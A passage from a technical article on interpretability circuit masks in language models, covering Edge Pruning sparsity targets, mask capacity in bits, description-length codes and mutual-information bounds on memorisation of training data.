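where s is the mask's current sparsity and t is the target. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the total, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. The multiplier λ₁ therefore rises while the mask is too dense and falls when it is too sparse. Because a square is never negative, λ₂ only rises.

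These terms amount to a price per edge that changes throughout training. Closing one of N gates raises s by 1/N, which lowers the added terms by about (λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − s))/N. Take λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 10 and GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges:

- If s is 0.1 below t, closing an edge saves 4/32,000, or 0.000125.
- If s equals t, it saves half as much.
- If s is 0.1 above t, it saves nothing. Beyond that, the terms push gates open.

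The squared term can also produce mask sizes that a fixed per-unit penalty skips. In the four-unit example with t = 0.5, λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 10, the total is lowest for two units, at 0.60, compared with 0.73 for three and 1.31 for one.

On its own, the squared term tends to leave the mask's sparsity short of the target t, because it pushes less as the gap closes. Bhaskar and colleagues include λ₁ to stop the sparsity from trailing t by a constant amount. A persistent gap keeps raising λ₁ until the sparsity reaches t, and the momentum can carry it past t.

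In the GPT-2 runs, the target sparsity t rises linearly from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. The gap between t and the mask's sparsity is small at first, so there is little pressure to close edges. With a final t of 1.1, the target rises by 0.00044 per step, or about 14 edges. A mask that keeps pace closes edges gradually, which leaves time for gradients from the divergence to separate useful edges from the rest. If t started at 1.1, both multipliers would climb from the first step, and the pressure could close useful edges before their gates had received much gradient from the divergence.

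A target of 1.1 is impossible to meet, since even an empty mask has a sparsity of 1. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend such targets because runs usually finish slightly below t, and a target above 1 keeps pushing towards higher sparsity. When the target is 1.1, t passes 1 at about step 2,270. From then on the gap is always positive, so λ₁ and λ₂ can only rise, and the size depends on how fast they rise and when training stops. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means its constraint can't be satisfied. For the last quarter of such a run, Edge Pruning effectively applies a rising penalty with no set endpoint. Bhaskar and colleagues can still get an exact size afterwards, when they round the gates.

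Setting a target does not remove the need for tuning. For one tiny transformer compiled from a program that reverses lists, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to apply too little or too much sparsity pressure. They solved this by training for 6,000 steps and raising t over the first 5,900. Tuning was easier for Ramirez and colleagues, who limited the average predicted probability in a classification task. Of the 20 step sizes they tried for λ, spread over six orders of magnitude, 15 hit the limit. None of the same 20 values did so when used as fixed penalties, though Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might well have found one that did.

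### Why Edge Pruning also gates whole nodes

Bhaskar and colleagues at first gave gates only to edges, and their runs tended to stall at low sparsity. They then added a gate to each node (each component that writes to the residual stream). An edge's effective gate is its own gate multiplied by the gate of the node it comes from.

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so each node has about 200 outgoing edges on average. Training with edge gates alone has to close each of a useless head's edges separately to remove the head, and each edge's loss gradient may be tiny and noisy. A node gate receives the combined gradient from all the node's edges, and closing the gate removes those edges all at once.

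According to the main text, the sparsity target in the GPT-2 runs applies only to the edge gates, but the appendix also lists a node target, which is 0.69 for the he/she task. In CodeLlama-13B, the node gates have their own Lagrangian term with a target of 0.7.

Node gates by themselves don't rule out any set of edges, because when every node gate is open, the edge gates can still produce any mask they could without node gates. Node gates do change how easily training finds masks in which whole nodes are missing. But if a node target closes 69% of the nodes, every edge in the circuit must come from the remaining 31%, which leaves fewer possible masks of a given size.

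### A target for the loss

Gao and colleagues fix the task loss at 0.15 and search for the smallest circuit that reaches it on each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. If the loss is 0.15 on every example, the right answer has a probability of about 86%. Guessing evenly between two answers gives a loss of 0.69.

This approach makes k a measurement. Two models that reach the same loss on the same task can need circuits of different sizes. Gao and colleagues compare how easy models are to interpret by taking the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks, so that one very large circuit doesn't dominate the result.

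Within each training run, however, they still use a fixed penalty per node. The gaps that occur with fixed penalties can therefore recur here, although the later adjustment of k can reach sizes that the training run missed. The search can also miss a smaller circuit that would perform just as well, so the reported k is an upper bound on the smallest possible size. When Gao and colleagues interpreted some of their circuits by hand, they had to remove leftover nodes that had a negligible effect on the loss.

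Cao and colleagues used a simpler search of this kind to find which layers of BERT matter for each grammatical task. They tried λ at 1, 5, 25 and 125, and chose the largest value that kept accuracy within 10% of a fully fine-tuned model's.

A loss target doesn't cap the information in a mask, because a stricter target allows more units. Gao and colleagues report that they can make circuits as accurate as they like by adding edges. If the last improvement needed to reach the target can only come from units that help with a few odd prompts, the search will include them, even though a fixed penalty per unit might have removed them.

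### Delaying the penalty

Cao and colleagues hold λ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raise it linearly over the next half, and keep it fixed for the final quarter. They chose this schedule to improve the search. Each gate can adjust to the task before the penalty pushes it to close, and the last quarter gives the gates time to settle at the fixed λ.

Methods with a target often include such a delay, though their papers don't call it one. Gallego-Posada and colleagues start λ at 0, so training initially minimizes only the loss. Edge Pruning does much the same by starting t at 0.

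Gao and colleagues tested a schedule when they trained their weight-sparse language models, before any circuit finding. They started with all the weights and reduced the number of non-zero ones over the first half of training. This helped only when they also raised the learning rate as the number fell. A schedule that helps with one learning rate may therefore not help with another, although the result concerns weights and may not carry over to masks.

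### Sharpening the gates

Continuous sparsification, introduced by Savarese, Silva and Maire (2020) for compressing networks, changes the shape of the gates during training instead of the penalty. Each gate is σ(βs), with no random noise, where s is now the gate's learned parameter and β rises during training. (Raising this β makes the gate harder, which is the opposite of what raising the hard-concrete temperature does.) At the end of training, a gate is set to 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise.

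| Parameter s | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 | Final gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1 |
| −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |

The penalty is λ times the sum of the gate values, which is an L1 penalty. Early on, it shrinks the gates and has the drawbacks of any L1 penalty. As the gates approach 0 or 1, the sum approaches the number of open gates, so the penalty approaches an L0 penalty.

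Sharpening also makes gates harder to change. The gate's slope with respect to s is βσ(βs)(1 − σ(βs)). For a gate at s = 0.5, this is 0.24 when β is 1, 0.07 when β is 10, and practically zero when β is 100. By then, only gates with s very close to 0 can still change.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used this method on a 58-million-parameter transformer that edits strings, for example by copying, reversing or swapping symbols. They trained one mask per operation, with a gate on each neuron's output. β rose exponentially after each pass through the data, up to a maximum, while λ stayed fixed. They also recovered exactly the right neurons in four small transformers compiled from known programs.

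*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies continuous sparsification to features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once. It describes ten masks trained with different penalty strengths, and nearly every feature in a smaller mask also appeared in the larger ones.

This suggests that changing the penalty mostly moves a cutoff along a fairly stable ranking of features. Edge Pruning's masks for a single task, however, varied considerably with the random starting point. Part of the difference may come from the lack of noise in continuous sparsification, and part from masking features instead of edges. Even a stable ranking may reflect memorised detail, because masks trained on the same prompts could all memorise the same things.

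### What a schedule does to information

A schedule can't raise the capacity of the final mask. If training ends with k of N units, the number of possible masks is the same however the penalty changed during training. But a schedule could change how much of that capacity the training data fills.

While λ is zero, the mask can use all N gates without penalty to fit the training prompts. Suppose one unit helps only with the name "Evan". Training on the task loss that Cao and colleagues use opens this unit's gate wider, just as it does for a unit that helps with every name. The later penalty should remove many units that help with only one name. If the unit lowers the loss by 0.3 on one of 150 prompts, it lowers the average loss by only 0.002, which is less than a penalty of 0.01 for keeping it. A unit that lowers the loss by 0.3 on every prompt lowers the average by 0.3, far more than the penalty,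 so it stays in the mask.

But a gate that has opened firmly during the free phase may be slow to close, because the hard-concrete penalty pushes only weakly on it. If training stops too soon, the unit for "Evan" could stay in the circuit even though its benefit is smaller than the penalty for keeping it. Continuous sparsification could also keep such a unit if β rises before the penalty has brought the unit's s below zero.

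The effect of an early phase without a penalty should depend on the loss. Edge Pruning rewards agreement with the full model, which a fully open mask already has, so this phase creates no pressure to close units that push towards the wrong pronoun. Training can still open some gates more firmly than others, depending on how much they matter on the training prompts, and this ranking may influence which edges are kept later.

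Applying the penalty at full strength from the beginning might close gates before it is clear from the loss which units matter, making the final mask depend more on the random start. Such a mask might hold less information about the training prompts, but also less about the model's mechanism.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. The overshoot that Gallego-Posada and colleagues observed shows that pressure early in training can affect a mask's size long after the mask has met its limit, but they measured size and accuracy, not information. A direct test would assign "he" and "she" to names at random, so that a mask could do well on the training prompts only by memorising them. Researchers could train masks of the same final size with and without the delay. If the delay lets a mask encode more of the data, the masks trained with it should get more of the random pronouns right.

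## How many bits can a mask of a given size hold?

To memorise 150 randomly assigned pronouns, a mask has to hold 150 bits, one for each choice between "he" and "she". Its capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of masks that training could have produced.

### Counting the masks

The number of masks that keep exactly k of N units is the binomial coefficient C(N, k) = N!/(k!(N − k)!), so the capacity of such a mask is log₂ C(N, k) bits. Keeping two of eight units gives log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits.

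Factorials become unwieldy for real networks. Stirling's approximation, ln m! ≈ m ln m − m, turns the formula into

log₂ C(N, k) ≈ N·H(k/N), where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

H is the binary entropy, the average information in a gate that is open with probability p. It is 1 bit when p is ½ and 0.14 bits when p is 2%. The approximation is always slightly too high. For a mask that keeps 640 of 32,000 edges, the error is 6 bits in about 4,500. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) uses the same quantity as an upper limit on how much information a pruning mask can contain about its training data.

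For a model with 32,000 edges, roughly the number in GPT-2 Small, the exact formula gives:

| Edges kept (k) | Share kept | Capacity in bits | Bits added by one more edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1% | 361 | 9.9 |
| 640 | 2% | 4,520 | 5.6 |
| 3,200 | 10% | 15,001 | 3.2 |
| 16,000 | 50% | 31,992 | 0.0 |
| 28,800 | 90% | 15,001 | −3.2 |
| 31,360 | 98% | 4,520 | −5.6 |

A mask that keeps 98% of the edges has the same capacity as one that keeps 2%, because the first can be identified by listing its 640 removed edges, just as the second can by listing its 640 kept edges. The L0 penalty on the larger mask is 49 times as high. An Edge Pruning run starts with every edge open, and only one mask keeps every edge, so the capacity at that size is zero bits. As the target sparsity rises, the number of possible masks grows until half the edges are closed, then falls.

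The last column is log₂((N − k)/(k + 1)), because C(N, k + 1) is C(N, k) multiplied by (N − k)/(k + 1). This is close to log₂((N − k)/k) unless k is very small. Below half density, each extra edge adds capacity, but less than the one before.

Capacity therefore shrinks more slowly than the circuit. Cutting a mask from 3,200 edges to 640 divides its size by 5 but its capacity by only 3.3. The average capacity per kept edge rises from 4.7 bits to 7.1 and reaches 11.3 bits at 32 edges.

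### Finer units hold more

When k is much smaller than N, the capacity is close to k(log₂(N/k) + 1.44) bits. At a fixed k, it grows roughly as k log N, so doubling N adds about one bit per kept unit.

Cao and colleagues divided the same part of BERT into 72 matrices, 55,296 neurons or 42 million weights. By the formula, a mask that keeps 20 matrices can hold 58 bits, one that keeps 20 neurons 254 bits, and one that keeps 20 weights 446 bits. All three masks receive the same L0 penalty if λ per unit is the same.

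Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of bits needed to specify which weights in their sparse language models are non-zero grows as L0 log N, where L0 is the number of non-zero weights and N is the total. A larger model with the same L0 therefore has more freedom in which weights are non-zero. This was an advantage for them because the larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret. In a mask over a frozen model, the extra freedom also gives the optimiser more ways to fit the quirks of the training prompts.

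The same count appears in research on masks over a model's input. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) study LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate which parts of an input matter by hiding random parts and measuring how the output changes. If five segments of an image matter, identifying them takes 21 bits when there are 50 segments and 31 bits when there are 200. Each query to the model supplies limited information, so with a fixed number of queries, no algorithm can reliably identify the right segments if the image is divided finely enough.

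Their theorem doesn't cover circuit masks, which are trained with gradients that pass through the model's internal activations. But a similar argument applies, because capacity is also the number of bits needed to pick out one mask from all masks of its size. If the model and training data don't fully determine the mask, the random seed determines the rest. This fits the finding that Edge Pruning masks trained from different starting points share only 50 to 70% of their edges.

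### The CodeLlama circuit in full

The largest model in which Bhaskar and colleagues looked for circuits was CodeLlama-13B, which they had evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The model gets 82% right when the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. They used Edge Pruning to train a mask on 3,840 expressions, and it kept 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges. The resulting circuit has a test accuracy of 79.25%.

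The paper doesn't calculate how many bits this mask could hold, but the capacity follows from the two edge counts:

1. One edge out of 3,872,820 takes log₂ 3,872,820 ≈ 21.9 bits to name.
2. Naming 1,041 edges one after another takes about 22,780 bits.
3. This list also specifies an order, which the mask doesn't have. Since 1,041 edges have 1,041! orders, removing the order saves log₂ 1,041! ≈ 8,940 bits.
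4. The capacity is therefore about 13,840 bits, or 13.3 bits per edge.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Capacity of a mask of any size | 3,872,820 |
| Capacity of a mask with 1,041 edges | About 13,840 |
| True/false answers to 3,840 expressions | At most 3,840 |

Restricting the mask's size removes 99.6% of its capacity. The remaining capacity is still 3.6 times the 3,840 bits in all the training answers. It would fall below 3,840 bits only if the mask kept 250 edges or fewer.

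The he/she circuit with 99.79% of edges removed also has enough capacity to encode the answers to its training prompts. It keeps about 67 edges of GPT-2 Small, which gives it a capacity of about 690 bits, and the correct pronouns for its 150 training prompts contain at most 150 bits. Its capacity would be too small only if it had 11 edges or fewer. The CodeLlama circuit is sparser, with 99.97% of edges removed, but has 20 times the capacity because CodeLlama has far more edges to choose from.

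These figures measure a mask's capacity, not how much of it the circuit uses. Storing any possible set of 3,840 answers would require a suitable mask for each of the 2^3,840 sets, and a count of masks doesn't show that such masks exist. Many masks of 1,041 edges probably produce the same outputs, and most would probably fail at the task altogether. The test accuracy also shows that the circuit does more than store answers, since stored answers would be of little help with new expressions. Part of the mask could still reflect quirks of the training set.

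3,840 bits is also not a limit on what training could put into the mask. Edge Pruning compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's, and a probability can carry more than the one bit in a true/false answer. The mask could also record details of the expressions themselves. But the answers add no information for a circuit that can already evaluate the expressions. The comparison with the answers shows only that the size limit by itself doesn't rule out memorising them.

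A second circuit for the same task shows that training doesn't choose edges at random. Bhaskar and colleagues found it by putting three worked examples in each prompt, and it keeps 1,464 edges. A mask of that size can hold about 18,750 bits. But the second circuit shares 653 edges with the first, while random masks of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. Given the first mask, specifying which 653 of its 1,041 edges to reuse and which 811 others to add takes about 12,070 bits, over a third less. Something common to both runs therefore determined much of which edges were kept, whether it was the model's own mechanism or features of the training expressions.

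### The length depends on the code

That saving is possible because the number of bits needed to transmit a mask depends on the code, and in particular on what the receiver already knows. Here are four codes for the 1,041-edge mask, for a receiver who has no other circuit to start from:

| Code | Length | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per gate | N | 3,872,820 |
| A list of edge numbers | k log₂ N | 22,780 |
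| The size, then the choice | log₂(N + 1) + log₂ C(N, k) | 13,865 |
| Independent gates, each open with probability k/N | N·H(k/N) | 13,849 |

The uniform code uses one bit per gate, so all 2^N masks have the same length. Cao and colleagues chose it for simplicity, but it overstates the description length of sparse masks. If one of their masks kept 5% of BERT's 55,296 neurons, encoding the number of neurons kept and then which ones would take about 15,800 bits instead of 55,296. The overstatement biases the comparison against their claim that masks are simpler than ordinary probes.

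*Extending the Use of MDL for High-Dimensional Problems* (2022) uses the list of numbers to describe which of p predictors a regression includes. Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. The code adds ½ log₂ n bits for the coefficient of each selected predictor, where n is the number of data points. A circuit mask with its gates rounded to 0 or 1 doesn't need these extra bits because it has no coefficients.

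*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) gives the code that states the size first. All N + 1 sizes have equally long descriptions, and so do all masks of the same size. The review also explains that, by the Kraft inequality, any probability distribution over masks has a code that describes each mask in −log₂ P bits, where P is the mask's probability (ignoring fractions of a bit). A code that gives short descriptions to small masks therefore amounts to a distribution that favours them. The review adds that using such a code requires only a hope that a few units will be enough, not a belief that the truth is sparse.

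### When an L0 penalty is a code length

The rule makes it possible to translate λ into a code. Suppose the training loss is the log-loss, −ln p for the probability p that the masked model gives to the right answer, averaged over n examples. Adding λ for each of k open gates and multiplying everything by n gives

total log-loss + nλk.

The total log-loss is the number of nats needed to transmit the n answers to someone who already has the prompts and the masked model. To build that model, the receiver also needs the mask. Suppose the code for the mask treats the gates as independent, each open with probability π. An open gate costs ln(1/π) nats and a closed one costs ln(1/(1 − π)), so the whole mask costs

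k ln(1/π) + (N − k) ln(1/(1 − π)) = N ln(1/(1 − π)) + k ln((1 − π)/π).

The part that contains N is the same for every mask, so it has no effect on which mask gives the lowest total. The rest is a fixed price per unit, and it equals the L0 penalty when

nλ = ln((1 − π)/π), or equivalently π = 1/(1 + e^(nλ)).

With a fixed λ, the mask that minimises the penalised loss also minimises the combined length of mask and answers under this code. A similar result holds when the loss is KL divergence from the full model, where the total is the expected number of extra nats needed to send answers sampled from the full model, compared with sending them to a receiver who has that model. In both cases, the match is exact only when every gate is 0 or 1.

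When λ is 0, π is ½, which gives the uniform code at one bit per gate. For the he/she task, with n = 150 examples and 32,000 edges, a λ of 0.01 adds a penalty of 1.5 nats per kept edge. This corresponds to a π of 18%, or an expected mask size of about 5,800 edges. An expected size of 67 edges corresponds to 6.2 nats per kept edge, which requires a λ of 0.041. For the CodeLlama circuit, an expected size of 1,041 edges corresponds to 8.2 nats per kept edge, so with 3,840 examples λ is about 0.0021.

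The penalty in nats is nλ, so the same λ implies a different code when the number of examples, n, changes. If the he/she training set doubled to 300 prompts and λ stayed at 0.041, the penalty would be 12.3 nats per edge, and the expected number of edges under the code would be less than one for the whole model. Louizos and colleagues avoid this by dividing λ by the number of training examples. In their digit-recognition experiment with a single λ, they set nλ to 0.1 nats per weight, so the penalty is 30 nats for a gate on an input, which has 300 weights, and 1 nat for a gate on a unit in the last hidden layer, which has 10.

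Cao and colleagues divide λ by the number of gates instead, so at λ = 1 it would take 55,296 examples for the penalty on a neuron gate to reach one nat. As the units get finer, the penalty per gate falls but the code length rises. The penalty on a single-weight gate is 768 times smaller than on a neuron gate, while naming one weight takes 9.6 more bits than naming one neuron.

Edge Pruning changes its penalty per edge during training, so the penalty doesn't correspond to any single code of this kind, but the final k still determines the mask's capacity.

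### When the price is too low

A code that states a mask's size and then which units it contains doesn't use the same number of bits for every unit. In CodeLlama, going from no edges to one adds 21.9 bits to the second part, while going from 1,041 to 1,042 adds 11.9. A fixed λ that matches the later figure adds 11.9 bits per edge from the first edge onward, so the total penalty is about 12,350 bits, some 1,500 less than log₂ C(N, k). The difference corresponds to the constant part of the code, which the penalty leaves out.

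A fixed penalty per unit is too low to match the bits each additional unit adds to log₂ C(N, k) when the mask keeps fewer than about πN units, and too high when it keeps more. A small λ implies a large π, so the penalty is too low for units in any sparse circuit. Louizos and colleagues note that AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing between statistical models, are L0 penalties with particular values of λ. The penalty per parameter is 1 nat for AIC and ½ ln n nats for BIC, where n is the number of examples. With 3,840 examples, these are 1.4 and 6.0 bits, far below the 11.9 bits that the 1,042nd CodeLlama edge adds. Neither penalty depends on N, so neither rises when there are more units to search through.

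The number of candidates matters because some useless units will look helpful by chance. Suppose the masked model is undecided on ten he/she prompts, and each of 32,000 irrelevant edges pushes each prompt towards "he" or "she" at random. An edge gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, so about 31 edges do. Opening one of them could reduce log-loss by up to 10 bits. Specifying which edge to open takes 15 bits, so a code that counts those bits rejects it as the first edge in a mask. But at λ = 0.01 the penalty for opening an edge is only 2.2 bits. An edge then needs luck on just three undecided prompts, and about 4,000 of the 32,000 edges would have it.

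Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, analyse this effect in regression, where the task is to choose which of m variables to include. Giving every variable a fixed prior probability, whether ½ or any other value that ignores m, provides no protection as m grows. They contrast this with a prior that matches the code for size and choice. That prior favours an empty model over any particular one-variable model by 30 to 1 with 30 candidates, and by 60 to 1 with 60. The penalty for adding a variable shrinks as the model grows. With 30 candidates, the prior favours a model with nine variables over one with ten by only 2.1 to 1.

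They tested both priors on simulated data with 10 real variables and up to 90 noise variables. With all 90, the prior with a fixed probability of ½ admitted 10 noise variables, and the other prior admitted none. But the stricter prior also excluded three real variables with moderate effects that the fixed-probability prior had kept. A circuit mask trained with a comparable penalty might lose units that make a real but small contribution.

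Scott and Berger distinguish this penalty from a second one in Bayesian regression, which comes from not knowing the coefficients' values and doesn't change when more candidates are added. The λ that Louizos and colleagues derive is closer to the second, because it represents the information in a kept weight's value. They start from a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn from a continuous distribution such as the normal (the slab).

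A mask over frozen weights has no new values to transmit, so under that interpretation λ would be zero and the entire penalty would be the gate term, which Louizos and colleagues dropped. If the prior opens each gate with probability π and training leaves every gate firmly at 0 or 1, the dropped term is ln(1/π) for an open gate and ln(1/(1 − π)) for a closed one. These are exactly the code lengths of the independent-gate code. Louizos and colleagues mention a prior under which gates are active 10% of the time, so an open gate would add ln 9, or 2.2 nats, more than a closed one. The term is smaller for gates that stay random. It is zero for an on/off gate that is still open on 10% of draws after training, because that gate matches the prior.

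## How much of the training data does a learned mask record?

A mask's capacity is only an upper limit on how much of the training data it records. The 67-edge he/she mask can hold about 690 bits, but it may record all 150 of its training pronouns or none of them. The amount it records is the mutual information between the mask and the training data, which is the number of bits the finished mask reveals about the particular examples used to train it.

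### Information about the sample

Let M be the mask and D the training set, a random sample of the prompts that express the task. Then

I(M; D) = H(M) − H(M | D).

H(M) is the uncertainty about which mask a training run will produce. H(M | D) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the training set, and it comes from the random seed. Here are four cases, the first three with four equally likely masks:

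| What decides the final mask | H(M) | H(M given D) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training set | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| The training set leaves two options and the seed picks one | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The seed | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Neither: every run gives the same mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, training may have used the data to locate the model's he/she mechanism. The mutual information is still zero because any other sample of names would have led to the same mask. It measures only what is specific to the sample, not what is true of the task in general. Edge Pruning's masks change with the seed, so H(M | D) is above zero and some of their capacity holds no information about the data.

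### Counting the mask as parameters

Kumar and colleagues built a theory of pruning on this quantity. Researchers can find small networks that train well if they first train a large network and then prune it, but they have had little success pruning before training. The explanation that Kumar and colleagues propose is that a mask learned from data works like a set of extra parameters. Their effective parameter count is

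p_eff = I(M; D) + b × (expected number of kept weights),

where b is roughly the number of bits needed to store one weight precisely enough.

Suppose two networks each keep 1,000 of 20,000 weights, and let b = 1. If the first network's mask was fixed before anyone looked at the data, its p_eff is 1,000. A mask of this size can hold about 5,720 bits, so if the second network's mask holds that much information about the data, its p_eff is about 6,720. Both networks have 95% sparsity and would have the same L0 penalty.

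Their theorem connects p_eff to how smoothly a network can fit noisy data. Smoothness is measured by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. With high probability, a network that fits n noisy examples, each with d input dimensions, has a Lipschitz constant of at least a constant times

ε√(nd/p_eff),

where ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level. To fit the noise and stay smooth, the network therefore needs a p_eff of about nd. If it keeps far fewer weights than that, the mask has to supply the rest as information about the data.

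The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The examples are independent, and the labels lie between −1 and 1.
- The inputs come from a limited number of distributions in which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost every draw. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property, called isoperimetry.
- The labels are noisy, so even the true rule would have an average squared error of σ², which is above zero.
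- The network's training error is at most σ² − ε, which means it has fitted some of the noise.
- The weights have a limited size, and the output changes at a limited rate as they change.

The proof starts from the fact that a function chosen without looking at the data would barely correlate with the noise in the labels. A network whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with that noise, and a strong correlation requires high mutual information between the network and the data. This mutual information is the sum of the information about the data in the mask and the further information in the kept weights, given the mask.

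A circuit mask leaves the weights frozen, so the weights add nothing to p_eff. In the version of the theorem for a finite set of functions, their contribution is the logarithm of the number of weight settings the mask allows, which is log 1 = 0 for a frozen model. p_eff therefore reduces to the mutual information I(M; D), and the number of kept units matters only because it caps I(M; D).

This is a good theoretical reason to distinguish size from information, but the theorem rarely applies to circuits. Edge Pruning trains its masks to match the full model's output, which the prompt determines, so there is no label noise to fit. Using task error as the loss may introduce a little, since some names belong to both boys and girls. It is also unclear whether text prompts satisfy the isoperimetry condition. Kumar and colleagues exclude the training of large language models, which are trained on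 each example only once and so don't fit below the noise level.

### One neuron per example

Kumar and colleagues also describe a toy network with frozen weights, like a circuit. It has one hidden layer with exponentially many neurons, and each neuron's input weights form a random vector w. The n training inputs are random vectors of length close to 1 in d dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1. Training can change only which neurons are kept.

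Each neuron outputs w·x − 0.8 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With so many neurons, some w will be very close to any given training input. For that input, w·x is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the neuron fires. The other training inputs are nearly perpendicular to that one, so their w·x is at most 0.1 and the neuron outputs 0. The mask memorises the data by keeping one such neuron for each example. If the fixed output weights include both signs, the mask can keep a neuron that also gives the right label.

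This mask keeps only n neurons, one for each training example, but the choice of each neuron records roughly where its example lies in d-dimensional space, which takes a number of bits proportional to d. The mask's information about the data therefore grows in proportion to nd. For 150 examples with 100 dimensions each, the mask keeps 150 neurons, while nd is 15,000.

Each of these neurons helps with only one example. If the network would otherwise be undecided on that example, the neuron lowers the average log-loss by at most 0.69/150, or 0.0046, so an L0 penalty of 0.01 per neuron would remove it. The penalty wouldn't remove a neuron that happens to help with several examples, and a target of 150 neurons would permit all 150 memorising neurons.

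The construction proves that a small mask over frozen random weights can store a whole dataset. But the construction needs exponentially many neurons, and its weights are random, whereas a language model's are trained. Nobody knows whether enough of GPT-2's 32,000 edges respond to single names for a mask to store data this way.

### Memorising noisy labels

To test the theory on ordinary networks, Kumar and colleagues measured how many noisy training examples a pruned network could memorise. In the simplest experiment, they assigned random yes/no labels to 30 random points in 30 dimensions and trained a network with two hidden layers on them. They counted a point as memorised only if the network predicted its label with high confidence, and they averaged the results over 250 networks and datasets. They ran similar tests on noisy photographs and noisy images of clothing.

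At the same sparsity, networks pruned by iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) memorised more than networks pruned before training. IMP trains the network, removes the smallest 20% of the weights, usually resets the others to their starting values, and repeats. Its mask therefore depends on a fully trained network, while the other methods use at most some early gradients or curvature.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the information in IMP's mask. But the kept weights also train on the noisy labels, and IMP may leave a network that is easier to train. Such a mask would help the network memorise the labels even if the mask held no information about them.

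They also used 1,000 examples to track how strongly a network's output correlated with the noise in its labels. The correlation rose while IMP trained the network and fell after each round of pruning. Adding noise to the gradients eliminated the correlation, which suggests that information about the label noise reaches the network through the gradients. The correlation measures the information in the whole network, not in the mask alone.

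Kumar and colleagues estimate the mask's information directly only in their smallest experiment, where they trained networks with 21 parameters on six examples with random labels. With fixed starting weights, each pruning method always produces the same mask from the same data, so H(M | D) is zero and the mutual information between mask and data equals the mask's entropy, H(M). They estimated H(M) by sampling up to 32,000 training sets and counting how often each mask appeared. Pruning after training gave higher mutual information than pruning before it. But at high sparsity every method removed an entire layer, and they doubt that the result is representative.

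This counting method won't work for a real circuit mask. A mask of 10 out of 21 weights has a capacity of 18 bits, which is small enough to sample well. With a capacity of hundreds or thousands of bits, every sampled mask could be different, and the counts would give poor estimates of the probabilities.

### What the bit count guarantees

Mutual information also limits overfitting. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new examples minus the loss on the training examples. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the expected gap is at most

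√(I/2n),

where I is the mutual information in nats. (The average is over training sets and random seeds, so one particular mask may do worse.)

The mask's capacity is an upper limit on I, so it gives a guarantee without measuring I. The CodeLlama-13B circuit's mask has a capacity of 13,840 bits, or about 9,590 nats, and was learned from 3,840 examples. The bound on the rise in error rate is therefore √(9,590/7,680), or 1.12, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't rise by more than 1.

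| Edges kept in CodeLlama-13B | Capacity in nats | Largest expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1,153 | 0.39 |
| 811 | About 7,680 | 1.00 |
| 1,041 | About 9,590 | 1.12 |

The bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the circuit has no more than five edges. Guaranteeing the same gap with all 1,041 edges would require about 480,000 training examples, 125 times as many as Bhaskar and colleagues used. The bound for the he/she circuit is also too large, at 1.26 for 690 bits and 150 examples.

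*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) gives a tighter bound based on the information that the result holds about each individual training example. This helps if a mask records a few examples in detail and ignores the others. It doesn't improve a guarantee based on capacity alone, because the information could be spread evenly over the examples, and then the two bounds agree.

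If the bound is above 1, the circuit's size doesn't rule out overfitting, but this doesn't show that the circuit overfits. A mask with no generalisation gap may still hold information about its training set. Suppose 1,024 of GPT-2 Small's edges have no effect on the output. If a mask keeps one of them, the choice of edge could encode 10 bits about the training names without changing any prediction. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that storing a copy of the data in a pruning mask would raise the mask's mutual information with the data without improving the network.

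### Five hundred times as much data

Held-out tests show that learned masks overfit much less than their capacity allows. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on indirect object identification, which involves working out which of two people received an object, using training sets of three sizes. Each method removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 Small's edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better.

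| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | Too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |

(Edge attribution patching scores each edge with a gradient-based estimate of its effect and keeps the highest-scoring edges.)

Edge Pruning ran for a fixed number of training steps, so it processed about 96,000 prompts in every run. A run with 200 examples repeated each one about 480 times, which gives a mask plenty of opportunity to memorise them, while a run with 100,000 used almost every example once.

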